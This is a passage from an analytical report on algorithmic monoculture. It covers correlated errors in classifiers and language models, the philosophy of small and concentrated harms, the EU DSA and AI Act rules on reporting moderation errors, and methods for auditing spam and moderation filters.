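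The results for shared models were mixed. Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a large model that someone else has trained on broad data, to their own task. Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some classifiers started from the foundation model CLIP, and others were trained from scratch. The researchers expected the classifiers that shared CLIP to overlap more in their errors, but the ones trained from scratch overlapped most. They suggest that these classifiers had all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only images they had seen, while CLIP had learned from a much larger set.

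The amount of overlap also depended on how developers adapted the foundation model. Training only a simple final step on top of an unchanged CLIP led to more overlap than retraining the whole model. The same was true of text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, although the researchers could compare only men and women as groups there, because the text datasets had no individuals in common.

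These experiments differ from the case of three spam filters. The census models predicted different facts about the same person, whereas spam filters all predict whether a message is spam, which probably gives them more opportunity to make the same mistake.

### Commercial services, 2020 to 2022

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial services sold for the same task. They used an existing record of how products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ performed on eleven datasets over three years. The record covered three services for each of three tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, recognising spoken commands and recognising facial expressions. On all eleven datasets, the three services failed on the same input more often than they would have if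 their errors were unrelated. The table shows five of the datasets, with ratios calculated from the published failure rates.

| Dataset | Failure rates of the three services | All fail, by chance | All fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP (reviews) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |
| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
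| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |

On WAIMAI, the most accurate service misjudged 11% of the reviews, and the other two services also misjudged 59% of those. On most of the datasets, the figure was about half, so an author whom the best service misread would have had roughly an even chance of finding a competitor that did better. However, these are failures on single reviews, recordings and photographs, and the data do not show whether the same people kept producing the items that every service got wrong.

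Improvements to individual services did little for the items that every service failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service improved by 303 reviews out of 12,000 on WAIMAI. It corrected 78 reviews that all three services had misjudged, but began to misjudge 78 others that its two competitors were getting wrong, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same. On average, only 10% of a service's improvement came on items that both competitors failed, although these made up 27% of the items it could have corrected. A falling average error rate can therefore leave people whom every service fails no better off.

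Human judgment does not guarantee an independent second opinion. Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin growths that biopsies had confirmed as malignant or benign. The dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did. But for the darkest skin tones, both models failed on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance, while for the lightest they did so 1.5 points less often than expected. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone.

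### Language models with the same wrong answers

Platforms have begun to replace trained classifiers with general language models, so it matters whether those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the match rate was 42%, against about 13% for random picks.

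When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also matched more often, even across companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced a connection.

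Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random picking is an easy standard to beat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. They also ran a more practical test, in which 20 models rated real CVs against real job descriptions and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% includes correct rejections as well as errors.

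All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. But the more accurate models overlapped more, so these results give no reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve.

### What chance would predict

These studies all compare the overlap they found with a baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Nikhil Garg worked on both that paper and the 2025 study of language models.

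Their main point is that some items are harder than others. Imagine two filters that each wrongly flag 100 of 1,000 legitimate messages. If their errors were unrelated, both would flag about 10 of the same messages. But 100 of the messages might be hard to judge, perhaps because they are very short, and each filter might wrongly flag 55 of those and 45 of the 900 easy ones. Even if the errors are unrelated within each group, both filters will flag about 32 of the same messages (100 × 0.55² + 900 × 0.05²). That is more than three times the number expected under the simple baseline, but it is the number expected by chance once the baseline accounts for difficulty.

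Jo and colleagues reanalysed the multiple-choice data with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The overlap between models shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs.

This could mean that the models were never very alike. But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, which can hide similarities between them. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, a question that all of them missed counted as hard, so their agreement on it seemed unremarkable. When other companies' models were added and some answered the question correctly, it counted as less hard, and the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. The same thing happened with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes. Shared failure is therefore hardest to detect when nearly every available system shares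 it.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Analysts therefore have to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to count as innocent, then check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. For the set of about 71 models, the researchers could not tell whether the remaining overlap was low because the models differed or because they were all too similar. In the larger set, models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, which the researchers take as evidence of some genuine shared failure.

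Toups and colleagues had considered difficulty in 2023 but kept the simple baseline because what is hard depends on who is judging. Their evidence on difficulty is mixed. Services were more likely to fail together on faces that human annotators disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly all annotators found easy. On the skin photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, the two models failed together no more often than expected by chance. Difficulty alone could explain the commercial services' results only if about a quarter of all items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

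For spam and moderation filters, the choice of baseline changes how we explain shared failures, but not how many people are shut out. If every filter rejects the same 10,000 honest senders, they are shut out whatever the cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A two-word message may contain too little information for any filter, in which case adding more filters will not help its author. A post in African American English is hard only for filters that were trained on too little of the dialect, and its speakers read it easily. An analyst who counts the dialect as a kind of difficulty will report that the filters behave independently and miss that they all lack the same data.

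### Training models to make different mistakes

Where shared data does cause the overlap, developers may be able to reduce it. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how to train several accurate models from one dataset so that they seldom all fail the same person.

The obvious method is to split the data and train each model on its own part. If each model then has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular sender, the chance that three models all misjudge that sender is only 0.1%. But each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, so three models need about three times as much data.

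Their other method reuses the whole dataset. Many training procedures involve random choices, such as the model's starting values. A procedure is "replicable" if, with those choices held fixed, it almost always produces the same model from different samples of data. The result then depends little on which examples happened to be in the sample, and most of the remaining variation comes from the random choices. Running the procedure again on the same data with new random choices therefore works almost like collecting new data. As long as a single run is fairly likely to get a person right, the chance that every run gets that person wrong falls exponentially with the number of runs.

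Retraining models on the same data doesn't help people who are missing from it. If one sender in 1,000 belongs to some unusual but legitimate group, a training set of 1,000 senders has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 senders. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data solves the problem. Posts in languages such as Quechua are scarce in everyone's training data, so collecting more of them is likely to help speakers of those languages more than varying the models.

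### The same number of errors, scattered or concentrated

Making filters differ does not reduce the number of errors. Three filters that each wrongly reject 5% of a million senders make 150,000 errors, whether or not they are copies. If they are copies, all three reject the same 50,000 senders and the other 950,000 are unaffected. If their errors are unrelated, only 125 senders are rejected by all three, but 142,625 are rejected by at least one. Spreading the errors out almost triples the number of people affected, so it needs a justification.

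Bommasani and colleagues use the idea of a threshold to explain why being refused everywhere is especially harmful. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they reason that a person is free if they have a sufficient range of options. Being refused one loan or job leaves that range largely intact, but being refused every loan or job does not. They also draw on Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that people excluded by a whole sector can no longer take part in society as equals. On this account, the refusal that removes a person's last option does far more damage than the one before it.

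The threshold is sharpest when one working option is enough. Someone who needs an online forum to talk about an illness can use any forum that accepts their posts. A charity that emails its supporters, however, cannot move them from Gmail to Yahoo. If they are spread evenly over three providers, the charity loses a third of its audience with each provider that blocks it, so the damage grows more steadily. Email may still eventually bring in less money than it costs.

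Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the argument from exclusion as it applies to hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though using many changes which ten. An applicant who narrowly loses the first job can get the next, because the winner is no longer competing. The simulations by Kim and colleagues even show some advantages of sharing a model when places are limited. When all employers used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better. People with little time to apply were also at less of a disadvantage, because applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

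However, this reply only works if the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would find work with varied algorithms than with a shared one. They regard that as unrealistic for jobs because it assumes extra vacancies, but spam filters and moderation systems normally do work this way. An inbox has no quota of legitimate messages, so accepting one honest newsletter does not push out another. Varied filters would therefore leave fewer honest senders blocked everywhere.

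Using different filters would also give dishonest senders more chances. If three filters each miss 5% of scammers and their errors are unrelated, about 14% of scammers will get past at least one, compared with 5% if the filters are copies. Each scammer who succeeds will reach fewer people, but for some kinds of fraud getting past one filter is enough. Hedden and Raghavan also mention that bias is easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in the combined effect of many. A vendor that learned its filter was penalising a harmless word could fix the error for every customer at once.

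### Arbitrary rules applied everywhere

The argument against concentration so far has been about how much damage it does. Creel and Hellman (2022) ask in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* whether it also wrongs the people it affects, particularly when the reason for refusing them is arbitrary.

They argue that a single decision wrongs nobody just by being arbitrary. One of their examples is a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. A rejected applicant could object that shoelaces have nothing to do with the job, but that amounts to complaining that the manager is bad at pursuing the company's interests, and the manager does not owe it to strangers to do that well. The manager would wrong an applicant by breaking a promise about the criteria or by rejecting people for their race, but then the wrong would be the broken promise or the discrimination.

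Creel and Hellman judge an arbitrary rule differently when it governs a whole sector. A hiring model might learn from data in which the few graduates of Williams College all happened to be poor employees. Williams graduates can work elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but if most employers use it, or use different models trained on the same data, a coincidence shuts those graduates out of much of the job market. Creel and Hellman think this broad exclusion is what wrongs them. In their view, arbitrariness matters only because exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule lacks even the weak justification of serving the employer's interests.

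Common fairness tests may not reveal the problem, because a model can have the same error rates for men and women, and for every racial group, while rejecting the same individuals wherever they apply. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend breaking up the dominance of single vendors and adding some randomness to decisions, so that someone rejected by one employer's system has a real chance with the next.

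By this reasoning, a spam filter that penalises the word "republic" does not wrong an honest correspondent as long as other filters let the message through. It becomes a moral problem if every provider's filter penalises the word or relies on the same blocklist, and it may become one if a single provider's filter handles most of the sender's correspondence. But Creel and Hellman are writing about jobs and loans, and their argument applies to email only where losing it is comparably serious. The loss is probably that serious for a small charity that raises most of its money by email, but probably not for someone whose jokes three websites keep deleting.

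Their argument thus applies to people whom every system refuses, and perhaps to people whom one dominant system refuses repeatedly. It gives no reason to object when a million people each lose a few seconds.

### Harms too small to notice

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), used the term "accumulative harm" for damage that no single contribution causes. One car's exhaust makes nobody ill, but the exhaust from a million cars may raise pollution enough to make people ill. Banning all driving would be absurd because driving is useful, but judging each car separately would mean allowing them all. Feinberg concluded that lawmakers have to limit total pollution and decide how much each source may emit.

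Wrongly filtered messages can build up in a similar way. A charity can lose some of its mail without much trouble, but if it loses too much, it can no longer reach enough donors to keep going. No single lost message ruins it, and perhaps no single provider does. Feinberg's idea applies whenever small losses fall on the same person or organization and together cross a threshold, whether they come from one filter repeatedly or from several filters at once. It is a reason to check the total loss as well as each decision. It doesn't apply to the million people who each lose a second, because none of them is near a threshold.

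In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that turns up a thousand pain machines by one notch. Each machine is attached to a different victim. Victims cannot feel a single notch, but a thousand notches cause severe pain. The result, as quoted in the New Statesman (2025), is that "none of the torturers makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse". Yet it is hard to believe that none of them does anything wrong.

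One response is to accept that a harm can matter even if nobody notices it. Another is to judge each torturer by what the whole group does. Parfit's book allowed both, but he soon abandoned the second. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together. If so, each torturer's act must be wrong because of what that act itself does or risks. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable. One relies on the claim that pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice.

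Much of this difficulty disappears when one company runs the filter, because that company causes all the harm. It chose one threshold for all messages and can foresee and measure the large effects of that choice, so nobody has to decide whether flagging any single message was wrong. The difficulty returns when several companies each cause part of the harm without coordinating, because each can truthfully say that its own part was trivial.

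In Parfit's example, each victim suffers many small harms that add up to severe pain. The example is therefore a good model for a sender who loses one message after another, or who loses a little at every provider. It does not show that a million separate annoyances, each to a different person who suffers nothing more, add up to a serious harm.

### Can trivial losses to many people outweigh a grave one?

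Some philosophers hold that sparing one person a great harm matters more than sparing any number of other people a small harm each. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), which opposes this view, quotes an example from Parfit's later work in which one person is given another year of life instead of any number of others being given another minute each. The view is attractive because no single person who misses out on a minute has a complaint comparable to that of the person who would lose a year. Likewise, if a million people each spend a second deleting a spam message, none of them loses anything worth mentioning, but a charity that can no longer reach its donors does.

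*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* replies that repeating the choice would leave everyone worse off. Imagine a million people who take turns being the one who could gain a year of life, while each of the others could gain a minute. If the year wins every time, each person gains one year but misses out on 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, so a rule that seems to protect each person leaves everyone with almost a year less of life than if the minutes had won every time. The chapter *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* takes small harms to many people even more seriously, suggesting that someone about to inflict a tiny harm on each of a great many people could, in some cases, be liable to be killed in their defence.

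The reply from repetition works well for ordinary spam, because everyone receives it and the same people lose time to it every day. Ten unwanted messages a day, at one second each, take about an hour a year from every user. That loss is worth preventing even without adding up losses across different people.

This argument works less well for errors that concentrate, because it depends on people taking turns at losing. If the same few small senders lose every time, repeating the choice does not leave everyone worse off. Most people gain a slightly cleaner inbox each day while those few senders bear the losses. Opponents of adding up have their strongest case here. They object only to summing losses across different people, so they can count everything that one sender loses and hold that no amount of convenience for others makes up for it.

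Taken literally, though, that would require a provider to let through any amount of spam to deliver one legitimate newsletter. A billion extra messages, at a second each, would take up about 32 years of other people's time. Anyone who thinks that is too much has accepted that trivial losses can add up, and has to decide how many of them outweigh the exclusion of one sender.

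## What European law requires to be measured

To weigh many small losses against a few grave ones, we need to know who bears the errors, and companies rarely publish that unless a law requires it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to publish error rates for their automated moderation. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI systems by purpose and imposes few or no obligations on most low-stakes systems.

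### Duties under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automation, they must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Micro and small enterprises are exempt.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report twice a year and, under Article 42, break the accuracy indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. They must pay for an independent audit every year and assess the "systemic risks" of their service, which include effects on free expression and discrimination. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, takes systemic risk to mean the large-scale effects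 of a platform's design rather than individual posts. Under that reading, a classifier that keeps removing one community's harmless posts could be a systemic risk, even if each removal is trivial.

Users can complain to the platform about a decision and then take the dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People who pursue a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most, so 52% is not the platforms' overall error rate. The number of cases is also tiny compared with the roughly 2.5 million complaints that TikTok alone receives each month.

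### What platforms call accuracy

The DSA does not define accuracy. Wei (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, objected that the term works poorly for rare violations and lets platforms get away with deficient reports. If 1% of posts break the rules, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Since July 2025 the European Commission has required a common template that includes precision, accuracy (the share of all items that the system judged correctly) and recall (the share of violating items that it caught). The first reports in this format came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. The table gives the overall figures that *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* collected from these reports. The last column shows the share of items that broke the rules, which can be calculated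 from the three measures if the platform based them all on the same items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 10% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
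| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's figures are an extreme case of Wei's problem. In a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules. The software would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag two or three harmless items. Its accuracy would be 98.9%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. These figures cannot reflect how YouTube's moderation works, since the platform also reported taking nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative in those six months. YouTube gave ranges where the template calls for averages, so the near-zero recall may come from how it filled in the form.

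TikTok seems to have measured something else. Social Media Today, a trade news site, describes the 97.6% as the share of automated decisions that TikTok confirmed as correct, and the 93.8% as the share of violating content it acted on without human review. The second figure leaves out violations that neither the software nor a moderator found, so it is not recall in the usual sense. These definitions would explain why almost every item behind TikTok's figures broke the rules.

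Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same items. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy would be at least 89%, even if the sample contained no harmless items that the software had correctly left alone. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or systems.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the reporting template as a way to compare platforms. The accuracy figures do not support that comparison. Pinterest's accuracy figure of 92% looks worse than Facebook's 100%, but Facebook's software missed nearly half the violations and Pinterest's missed 7%.

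Precision is more useful to someone whose post has disappeared, but even high precision leaves many mistakes. Facebook reported that it took about 172 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its rules in the second half of 2025. If 4% of them were wrong, that is about 6.9 million mistakes, though many of the actions were suspensions of fake accounts, which may have a different error rate.

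Appeals offer a rough check on these claims. At TikTok's stated precision of 97.6%, its 259 million actions would include about 6.2 million mistakes. But *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that 46% of complaints to TikTok led to a full or partial reversal. That is about 6.9 million reversals in six months, more than the implied number of mistakes, even though many people with a valid complaint never make one. Some complaints concern decisions by human moderators, and a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. The figures therefore do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that 97.6% is too high.

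Reversal rates are no better for comparing platforms. LinkedIn reversed 69% of the decisions users complained about, and X only 6%. But three in four of the complaints X received never reached a decision, so its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it makes fewer mistakes.

A company can also make errors look rare by choosing a large denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in a quarter at under 0.1% of hundreds of billions of items. For 200 billion items, that could mean up to 200 million wrongful removals. Meta's own estimate that one or two in ten removals were mistakes gave a much higher rate because it counted only posts that had been removed.

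### A large language and a small one

Of the four platforms that reported by language, Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages and X covered seven. LinkedIn appears to have covered 22, although *Disarranged Harmonization* also describes its figures as a breakdown by country. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts. A breakdown by country groups Hungarian speakers in Romania with everyone else there, so it can hide the gap that the law is meant to expose.

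The clearest published comparison, in Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), uses an older measure called the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals and other actions that Meta later reversed. The report gives this rate for each language for the first half of 2025, and smaller languages did not consistently have higher rates. Maltese had the highest, at 24.7%, but Slovenian had the lowest, at 5.9%, and Estonian and Irish were almost as low. The rate was 23.1% for Italian, 20.6% for Spanish and 10.7% for English.

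A low overturn rate can mean that the software makes few mistakes or that few wrongly removed posts are restored. Suppose a tenth of automated removals are wrong in each of two languages. If 80% of the affected users in one language appeal successfully, its overturn rate is 8%. If only 30% do so in the other, its rate is 3%, and its moderation looks better because fewer of its mistakes were reversed. Meta acknowledges that it does not reverse every error and that not every reversal corrects one, and calls the rate a "directionally approximate" indicator. To find out which explanation is right for Slovenian, someone would have to recheck a random sample of removals.

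The average in Meta's report can also mislead. The overall overturn rate was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. The language figures cover ordinary content on Facebook, while the overall figure also includes Instagram and, it seems, account closures and advertisements. Facebook's software closed about 105 million accounts in that period, mostly for reasons such as being fake, and removed about 19 million pieces of ordinary content. Few owners of fake accounts get them back, so these closures probably lower the average. Someone who posts in Italian and reads that Meta reverses 4% of its automated decisions would underestimate their own risk by a factor of more than five.

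### Whether the reports could reveal concentration

Even a perfect breakdown by language would not show whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same people, because precision is the same whether 4,000 people each lose one post or 200 people each lose 20.

The reports give some indication of where errors are concentrated. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU complained about 396,344 removals for nudity or sexual activity, and Meta restored 218,366 items, or 55%. For hateful conduct, it restored 12%. These percentages are approximate because some of the restored items relate to earlier complaints. The report does not include data on whose posts were removed. Errors in the nudity category could fall heavily on transgender users, who in Haimson and colleagues' survey often described having harmless posts removed as "adult". They could also fall on breastfeeding mothers, art museums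 or no particular group.

The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record the reasons for each moderation decision. The eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization* filed 630 million records for the second half of 2025. To protect privacy, the records do not identify users or posts, so nobody outside the platform can count how many decisions affected one account. Many decisions are also missing from the database. X reported taking about 21 million actions on its own initiative but filed none of them.

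According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also obtain internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. A team could request the number of overturned removals per account in each language, without names. Of the DSA's tools, this one has the best chance of directly measuring how concentrated the errors are. But researchers would have to request the data and get it, and platforms have often made access difficult.

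The yearly audits are less promising. An auditor checks whether a platform meets its legal obligations. For accuracy, this means checking a number that the law does not define precisely. According to its 2025 audit report, X itself is responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks" where the requirements need them. An auditor could therefore approve a platform that measures only averages. The accountancy firm KPMG (2026) found that audit results were improving overall but that moderation and transparency reporting remained weak.

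These duties leave out many people. The language breakdown omits Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which millions of EU residents speak, and regional languages such as Catalan. It also gives only one figure for each official language, so a classifier could fail on a dialect without changing the published figure much. No rule requires error rates by ethnicity, religion or sexuality.

Email is also mostly outside these requirements. The DSA's definition of an online platform covers services that spread content to the public, and an email goes to chosen recipients, so the duties on languages and systemic risks do not apply to Gmail's spam filter. They also do not apply to companies that only sell moderation software. If a thousand small forums rent the same filter, it might screen more posts than a large platform does, but no forum has 45 million users and the vendor does not host the posts.

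### How the AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act covers AI systems regardless of who runs them, but it does not close these gaps because its duties depend mainly on a system's intended use. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for a list of "high-risk" ones. For some others, including chatbots and deepfakes, it requires only disclosure, and for the rest it imposes no specific duties.

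The law classifies systems by use because the same technique can do little or great harm. A text classifier that causes a nuisance by misfiling a newsletter can deprive someone of a career by misfiling a job application. The high-risk list, in Annex III, therefore includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Suppliers of these systems must examine the training data for bias, state the systems' accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible.

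Spam filters are the European Commission's standard example of minimal risk. Moderation classifiers are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) note in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that the Act does not address content moderation, which it leaves to the DSA. A company whose system is not high-risk can follow a voluntary code of conduct, but the AI Act does not require it to measure the system's errors or find out whom they affect.

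AI-writing detectors are harder to classify. Annex III includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests, so a university that runs exam answers through a detector would probably be using a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the same software is high-risk when it checks an essay written at home, although the student can face the same misconduct hearing.

The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Universities and detector companies therefore have until December 2027 to settle whether checking essays counts as a high-risk use.

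The amendment also helps companies that want to look for bias. Checking whether a filter makes more mistakes with one ethnic or religious group usually requires data on people's ethnicity or religion, which European data-protection law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the amendment extends the legal basis for some processing of such data. Companies therefore have less legal reason not to check, but the amendment does not oblige the maker of a spam filter to do so.

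### The stakes of one decision, or of all of them

There are good reasons to sort systems by the stakes of a single decision. A company can tell before launch whether its product will screen job applicants, but harm that builds up over millions of decisions becomes visible only later. Strict duties would also slow updates to systems such as spam filters, which have to change constantly as spammers adapt. If each change required new documentation, more spam would get through. Regulators also have limited staff, and a list that included every classifier would leave them less time for the systems that decide who gets a loan.

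This approach is flawed because it assumes the typical error is the one that matters. In the example of the 2,500 senders, 215 could not get a single message through. The AI Act would treat a hiring tool that wrongly rejected 215 applicants as the kind of system that needs careful testing, but it does not require anyone to check whether a spam filter has cut 215 small charities off from their donors.

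Under the Act, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and when it does so it must consider whether the harm could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group. However, it can add uses only in areas the list already covers. Those areas don't include email or moderation, so adding them would require a new law.

Making spam filters high-risk would be excessive, because the argument from volume supports a duty to count errors, not all the requirements designed for hiring and policing. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could publish how its false positives are spread across senders without documenting every update to its filter. The DSA already imposes duties based on size, and the same principle could apply to large email providers and to vendors whose filters run on many small sites. The main objection is that detailed error figures might help spammers,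 but a figure such as the share of legitimate senders who lose more than half their mail would tell them very little.

### Unintended discrimination in American law

The United States has no general law requiring platforms to publish error rates, but its discrimination law has long included a test of aggregate effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer's neutral rule can be illegal if it excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, even if nobody intended that effect, unless the rule is necessary for the job. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a claimant starts by comparing how often each group succeeds across many decisions and does not have to show that any one rejection was wrong.

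The test applies only in certain areas, chiefly jobs and housing, and only to protected characteristics such as race and sex. Spam filtering involves neither jobs nor housing, and small senders are not a protected group. When the Republican National Committee sued Google under a California anti-discrimination law, it lost partly because it was not a Gmail customer.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule for employment into statute in 1991, so the order could not repeal it, and rejected applicants can still sue on their own. But the employer usually has the figures they need, and applicants have to suspect a disparity before a court will make the employer disclose those figures.

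## How to audit a low-stakes system for aggregate effects

An aggregate audit checks how a system's errors are spread across all its decisions, rather than whether a single decision was right. The law seldom requires one, so either the company must choose to do it or outsiders must attempt it without the company's records.

A lower average error rate doesn't show that a system has improved for everyone. In November 2026, Meta said its newer AI moderation systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers, while employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, because mistakes in other languages can rise while the total falls.

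### What to count

The auditor has to choose whether to count messages, people or organisations, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the 900,000 legitimate messages sent by a mailing company, and 5% of the 100 legitimate messages sent by each of 1,000 clubs. The false-positive rate is 0.59% across all messages, but the average rate per sender is about 5%, because the company is only one of 1,001 senders. To find out whether a filter is cutting anyone off, the auditor should count by sender.

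The auditor also has to decide what counts as legitimate mail before looking at any results, because people don't always want the mail they signed up for.

### Passed items as well as flagged ones

An auditor who reviews only flagged items can measure the filter's precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. To estimate the false-positive rate and how much abuse the filter missed, the auditor also needs a sample of the items that passed. Wei ran a simple ten-keyword filter on about 1.7 million online comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, and 58% of its removals were right, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments. A review of the removed comments alone would have missed the other 67%.

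A company with its own logs can save a lot of work by sampling flagged and passed items separately. Suppose a group sends 100,000 messages and a spam filter flags 3,000. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged messages and find that 200 (40%) are legitimate, which implies 1,200 wrongful flags. They also read 500 of the passed messages and find ten spam messages, which implies that about 95,000 of the passed messages are legitimate. The false-positive rate is then 1,200 out of about 96,300 legitimate messages, or 1.25%, with a margin of error of about 0.13 percentage points. If the reviewers had read 1,000 messages at random instead, they would have found only about a dozen wrongful flags, and the margin would have been about 0.7 points.

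Wei used a second classifier to sort the passed comments into bands by how toxic they looked. Sampling from each band reduced the labelling by up to half. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but cannot bias the result, because a person still assigns every label.

The reviewers should not know what the system decided. Ideally, they should also have learned the rules independently of it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three Meta researchers (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), warns that if the system and its reviewers misread a policy in the same way, the audit will look good and nobody will notice the problem. For posts in a dialect, at least some reviewers should speak it.

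When wrongful flags are rare, even a small rate of reviewer error can greatly inflate the number counted. Suppose a filter flags 9,500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, and reviewers misjudge 3% of each. They will call 285 spam messages legitimate and miss 15 of the wrongful flags, and so count 770 wrongful flags instead of 500. A second reviewer who rereads those 770 messages without knowing the first verdict should catch most of the 285 mistakes.

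### How many items an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for comparing error rates between two groups. If the auditor takes the same number of legitimate items from each group, the number is:

items per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

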